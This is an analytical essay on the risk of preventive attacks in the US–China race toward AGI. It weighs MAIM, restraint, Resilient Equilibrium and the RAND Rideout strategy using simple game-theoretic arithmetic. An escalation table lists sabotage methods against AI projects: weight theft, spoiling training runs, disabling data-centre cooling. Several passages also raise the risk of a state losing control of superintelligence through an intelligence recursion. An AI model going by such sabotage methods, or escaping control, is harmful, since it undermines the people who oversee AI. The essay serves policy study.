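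The threat to destroy TSMC's plants might not deter China at all. China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, so its main reason for invading would remain. Because American export controls already keep the best AI chips from China, losing the plants could hurt the United States and its allies more. It might even help China politically, because some Americans would see less reason to fight for the island.

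A plan to bomb Taiwan's largest company also creates distrust, because Taiwanese people who hear of it may well wonder whether their ally would rather destroy the island's industry than defend it. An automatic trigger would make the threat more credible, but a feint or a false alarm could set it off. Remote disabling is gentler because the owner can reverse it if the invasion fails. However, it makes ASML's other customers wonder who could switch off their machines, and it would give hackers a reason to look for the switch.

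Dependence on foreign suppliers avoids most of these problems, because the chip plants would stop without anyone giving an order. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that for this reason there was no need to blow them up. The argument is convincing for the first years of an occupation but weaker for the longer term, because a machine that no longer prints chips can still be taken apart. Dozens of complete machines would be a considerable help to Chinese engineers trying to build their own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a group of these engineers, some of them formerly at ASML, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, although it had not yet made working chips.

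## The proposal to deter AI dominance by sabotage: does fear of losing the race cause attacks?

Bombing a data centre is easier than occupying one, and some strategists expect fear of a rival's AI to lead to such attacks. In August 2026 a report from the think tank CNAS (2026) asked Washington to consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to being first with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The options included strikes before China had built AGI. Critics called the idea reckless, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

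Attacking a rival's AI project for fear of losing the race would be a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects to be weaker later. If AGI is as powerful as its builders hope, the target would be a strategic asset, unlike most machines that states have captured so far. There is no public evidence that any state has attacked a rival's AI project for this reason. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres came in a war that had already started over other matters. The arguments therefore rest mostly on theory, war games and the history of nuclear weapons.

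### Why the stronger side's promises are worth little

War destroys wealth that both sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a strong country with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. The weak country could hand over 80 per cent of whatever they are quarrelling about, and both would avoid the losses of war.

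The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such deals fail. One reason is that each side has secrets about its own strength and reasons to bluff. Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same planes over a parade twice to make its air force look bigger. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to be generous later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

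Imagine two states that will divide a prize worth 100 once, tomorrow. War costs each side 10. The weaker state would win a war with probability 50 per cent today but only 20 per cent tomorrow, because its rival is about to finish a much better AI model. If the weaker state attacks now, it can expect

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

If the weaker state waits, its rival could fight tomorrow and expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so the rival will not settle for less than 70. That leaves the weaker state with at most 30, so it attacks instead of waiting.

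War leaves both sides worse off, since an even split would give each of them 50 and a war today gives each of them 40. To avoid the war, the stronger state would promise an even split, but its rival knows that the stronger state could take 70 or more later. Delaney argues that advanced AI makes this problem unusually severe. States keep treaties largely because other countries can punish them for breaking one, and nobody could punish a state with overwhelming power.

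### How theft can reduce the pressure to attack

Now suppose that the weaker state might steal the model. Assume also that the two sides split the gains from peace equally. A war tomorrow would waste 20 in total, so each side gets what it would expect from the war plus 10. Without the model, the weaker state gets 10 + 10 = 20. With it, the odds are equal again and the weaker state gets 40 + 10 = 50. If *q* is the probability that theft restores equal odds, waiting is worth

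20(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 20 + 30*q*

Waiting and attacking now are both worth 40 when *q*, the chance of restoring the balance by theft, is two thirds. A state with an 80 per cent chance expects 44 from waiting, so it stays at peace. If the owner improves its security and the chance falls to 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 35, and the state attacks. Better security can therefore increase the pressure to attack.

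More generally, attacking pays if

(1 − *q*) × *D* > *c*

where *D* is the amount the weaker state stands to lose if it falls behind (30 in the example) and *c* is what a war would cost it.

Several strategists have made similar points without the arithmetic. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that the theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it came to believe it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

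The example uses invented numbers, and its result depends on several assumptions, most of all how much harm a war would do to the weaker state. If that harm is 30 or more, attacking never leaves that state better off, even if theft is impossible. A nuclear war would do far more harm than that, so the example applies mainly to attacks that their planners expect to stay limited. The result also depends on how the two states divide the gains from peace. If the stronger state kept them all, only certain theft would prevent the attack, but if the weaker state got them all, a one-in-three chance of theft would be enough.

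Even a successful theft may not restore equal odds, because that takes a great many chips and the owner will keep improving its own version. If theft succeeds 80 per cent of the time but only half of the successful thefts restore the balance, *q* is 40 per cent and waiting is worth 32. The owner will also still offer only 20 unless it knows about the theft. If the thief reveals it, the owner may think the thief is bluffing, so a secret theft could lead to the kind of war that Fearon blamed on private information.

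Finally, the example leaves out immediate transfers. If the stronger state could hand over something worth 20 now and could not take it back later, waiting would be worth 40 even without theft.

Developers still have reason to secure their servers, since terrorists and criminals would also like to steal a frontier model. But a government that helps its developers secure their models may need to reassure its rivals at the same time.

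### What MAIM proposes

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning the temptation to attack into a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and because every state would expect this, none would make such a bid.

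They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might find every enemy submarine or build a working missile shield, and so escape nuclear retaliation. They think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. Progress could then be so fast that a lead of a few months would become an enormous advantage.

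States would have reason to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance even if they trusted the rival, because it might lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a greater than one in ten chance of losing control.

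They also argue that sabotage is fairly easy. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still bribe an employee or hack the computers. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their escalation ladder starts with covert attacks.

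| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

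A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing weights has the same purpose as an attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. By this reasoning, theft could count as sabotage even though the owner's copy still works. In the example above, both theft and an attack would reduce what the weaker state stands to lose.

MAIM also includes measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they might respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, and develop better cyberattacks so that they would not need missiles. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. The inspectors might be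 AI systems that reported only whether a site was following the rules, so that neither side learned the other's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last decades, and hope it would give states a reason to accept such inspections.

The same strategy calls for strong security to keep model weights away from terrorists, but this could undermine peace if theft by states helps to preserve it. Security that stopped criminals but not leading intelligence services would serve both aims, and the third of RAND's five security levels roughly fits that description. This balance would be hard to maintain as criminals' tools improve.

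### Could a rival see the danger in time?

MAIM depends on states knowing how far their rivals' AI has advanced. Satellites can count data centres, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that computing power, chips and buildings are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, which needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, across many laboratories at once. Spies could find out more, but the state they targeted would have trouble telling whether they meant to monitor a model or steal it.

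Mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough in one case out of 20, and analysts notice 90 per cent of the real cases but also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of the harmless ones. In 1,000 cases they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be wrong. More cautious analysts would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the real cases.

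Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that their proposed inspections would reduce it. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a government that has promised to act on warnings about a rival's progress will find it harder to ignore a doubtful one. Inspections also require the rival's consent.

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out a circularity in the proposal. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but it needs inspections to know when its threat applies. It could threaten something else until the rival agreed to inspections, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

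Even if states could see everything their rivals were doing, they would still have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project. This is harder than recognizing a nuclear launch because AI improves in small steps, and a rival can always say that its latest step was a small one. Abecassis adds that a model trained to be good at ordinary programming will probably also be good at AI research, and that its abilities can grow after training as developers give it better tools. Developers often cannot predict how capable their next model will be.

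Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and say that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by bringing down the American power grid.

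The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while AI research could be automated gradually. If the share done by machines rose from 60 to 95 per cent over two years, a rival might not be able to say on any particular day that the line had been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, so a government that respected the red line would have to stop its own companies.

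Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Abecassis about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis considers it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for a rival to identify it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They suggest that if this proves too short, inspections would let states set an earlier red line.

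### Would sabotage stop the project or start a war?

A training run is easier to repair than a factory. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to an undamaged one. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have damaged. He has also seen war games in which the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but never stopped either. The games are a small sample, and the players had to guess how well each attack would work.

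Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gave up its project would lose about as much as one whose project was sabotaged. A hypothetical example supports their view. If a project costs 5 and would bring its owner 100, the owner comes out ahead on average unless sabotage succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time. MAIM would therefore need either extremely reliable sabotage or a threat to damage something besides the project, and Abecassis warns that threatening other targets carries a much higher risk of escalation.

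Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to defences, and each new act of sabotage would show that its opponents were serious. If it still refused to negotiate, its intentions would be clear. This is a reasonable case for using MAIM to gain time, but if both sides lose the same amount of time, the gap between them stays much the same. The delay is worthwhile only if they use it to agree on inspections or make their systems safer.

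The risk of escalation grows as the sabotage becomes more severe. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might fear nuclear war even more than American dominance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Neither side attacked the other during the Cold War because neither could gain by attacking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would be constantly ready to do so.

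Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence because they see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor. They expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They also think critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. MAIM disrupts a project before it is finished, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, so a state does not need to retaliate or even identify an attacker.

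A state that sabotages a rival's AI project while it is still far from completion has a doubtful claim to self-defence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller notes that a war to forestall an imminent attack may be legal, but a merely preventive war usually is not. Anonymous sabotage is also risky because the victim may blame the wrong country. The comparison with Iran supports MAIM less than it seems to, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

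### How likely is a preventive attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. RAND researchers reach a more reassuring conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

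The example with the prize of 100 includes the shift and the cost, but it assumes that the attack works and that the stronger state will take all it can. Expectations about how the stronger state will behave help explain why Britain is not planning to bomb American data centres. An American monopoly on AGI would weaken Britain's relative position too, but the British do not expect the United States to use it to conquer them.

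Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusions. According to Clark, Burdette and Demelash consider attacks most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the leaders expect these to come quickly and to last.

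The arithmetic alone does not explain why a monopolist would be more likely to attack. Suppose that a state with AGI would win a war with probability 80 per cent now but 50 per cent once its rival catches up. It can expect 70 from attacking and 50 from waiting. The weaker state in the original example, if it has no chance of theft, can expect 40 from attacking and 20 from waiting, so both states gain 20 by attacking. But the monopolist already knows that AGI works and may have new weapons that would reduce its losses in an attack. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against a rival that may already be stronger.

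History mostly supports the view that such attacks are unlikely. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve this monopoly, although even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested doing so. American officials also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but never tried. Israel did destroy an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq, unlike the United States and China today, had no nuclear weapons.

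These cases are less reassuring about the lower steps of MAIM's ladder. An attacker loses little by covert sabotage, which may never be discovered. If *c* falls from 10 to 1 in the example and the attack works equally well, attacking is the better choice unless the chance of catching up by theft is nearly 97 per cent. Real sabotage would rarely work as well as a successful war, but states could still carry out a good deal of it in secret even if war is unlikely.

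### Making a promise believable

The leading state could try to make its own AI project less frightening instead of threatening a rival's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not engage in "trampling", which means using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest consider this a plausible option but do not claim that it is the best one.

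The obvious way for a state to commit to respecting other states' sovereignty is to make a public promise that would be damaging to break. Another is to make violations difficult or impossible, for example by training AI models to respect other states' sovereignty, or by using hardware that prevents an AI from having certain capabilities. Such restraint has some precedent. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

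A promise to share is needed because the balance of power will change, and it has to hold after that change. If the stronger state in the example breaks a promise of an even split, it gets 80 instead of 50, so it will keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 30. If AI made the prize ten times larger, the penalty would have to exceed 300, and a damaged reputation might no longer be enough. Even if China believed the current American president, it could not be sure that the next one would keep the promise, or what either would want after gaining such power.

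The promise does not have to fully convince a rival. If the weaker state believes with probability *r* that it will get an even split, waiting is worth 20 + 30*r*, the same formula as for theft. If there is a 40 per cent chance of restoring the balance by theft and an independent 50 per cent chance that the promise will be kept, the chance that at least one of them works is 70 per cent. Waiting is then worth 41, just enough to prevent an attack. This fits Patell and Guest's conclusion that restraint is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain powerful new capabilities alone, but easier if its rivals are unsure about its abilities and intentions.

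Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Katzke (2025) is more hopeful, and argues that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer to hold back together, and each races only because it fears that the other will. If losing control of superintelligence is as serious a risk as MAIM's supporters say, there is good reason to think both sides would prefer to hold back.

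Mazarr combines restraint with protection in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would keep watching the other and investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and would make its infrastructure and society harder to damage. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

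### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, proposes a strategy that relies less on trust. The United States would prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI. It would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little, and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when both sides learned to protect enough weapons to strike back after an attack.

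Both parts of Rideout would reduce the motive for war in the example. If hardening cut the weaker state's chance of winning a war today from 50 to 30 per cent, attacking would be worth only 20, no more than waiting without theft. The ability to counter new weapons would help whichever state had fallen behind. If that state still had a 45 per cent chance of winning tomorrow, waiting would be worth 45, and it would not need to attack.

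MAIM and Rideout give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them exposed, because a state that fortifies them may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. Mueller argues that most such protection adds little offensive power and so gives rivals little reason to feel threatened. His argument is convincing for spare power supplies or a network of smaller sites, but less so for a single enormous underground facility that trains a secret model, since a rival might worry more about the model than about the fortifications.

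Rideout also has a timing problem, because a rival that sees strong defences under construction may attack before they are ready. This is the commitment problem again. A government could lower this risk by adding protection gradually, or by spreading new data centres over many sites from the start. Burdette and Demelash also favour dispersed sites, but Mueller warns that resilience can be expensive and that an attacker will look for whatever remains unprotected.

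Measures that keep data centres running after an attack make sabotage less useful, but measures that stop the theft of weights can make it more tempting. A resilience programme may include both kinds of measure, since the same guards and software often protect against spies and saboteurs.

### Is there a decisive advantage in being first?

Each of these proposals depends on how much a state would gain by reaching AGI or superintelligence first, and how long the advantage would last.

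| Proposal | What it assumes about being first | How it would prevent war |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Sole possession of superintelligence could bring total dominance | Fear of sabotage keeps states from trying |
| Restraint | Dominance may be impossible, but rivals could still fear it | The leader makes its peaceful intentions believable |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Gains come gradually and unevenly | Both sides promise not to attack, and become harder to damage |
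| Rideout | The belief in a lasting advantage is dangerous, whether or not it is true | Attacks achieve little, and states can counter new weapons |

Even people who take superintelligence seriously disagree about whether a country that alone developed it would gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks this is more likely than not. A reader who had spent some time on the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent. Wildeford and Delaney list several reasons for doubt, including theft, the small gap between American and Chinese models, and the possibility of protecting nuclear weapons from AI-enabled attacks.

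CNAS likewise says that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would first have to find valuable uses for it that cost less than the alternatives. This uncertainty weakens the case for striking Chinese data centres, which CNAS also suggests. According to RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), an early lead could bring only temporary gains, or it could reinforce itself until it became permanent.

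Fearon himself makes the most detailed argument against a decisive advantage, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, the bigger and stronger side usually won a war. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, so the side that cares more can beat the stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard for anyone to invade. Even if AGI made the United States far richer, invading North Korea would be no safer.

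To escape this, a state would need either to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to stop every one of them from arriving. Fearon thinks that AGI is unlikely to make either possible. A first strike would have to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores all at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. Suppose that an enemy has 300 weapons and that each attack on one succeeds independently with probability 99 per cent. The chance of destroying them all is

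0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Even at 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one survived would be about one in four. The defender could also add decoys, keep its control systems off all outside networks, or smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country in advance.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash generals or control whole populations, though he considers such powers fanciful. He also accepts that AI could help a state take territory its opponent does not consider vital, or make a first strike somewhat more tempting in a crisis. His argument is therefore much stronger against fears of total domination than against fears of losing a war over Taiwan. He still accepts the commitment problem he described in 1995, but he thinks that *D*, in the terms of the example, is too small, and nuclear war too destructive, to justify an attack.

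Leaders may not accept Fearon's argument, however, and they will act on what they believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences, but real officials in a hurry might also skip the steps that would catch a false alarm.

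The experts in Kreps and colleagues' volume disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous because it pushes companies and governments to neglect safety and security.

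The United States and China do not currently seem to expect a sudden defeat. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or imitate the results and apply them better. A country with that plan would have a strong reason to keep spying on American data centres and little reason to bomb them.
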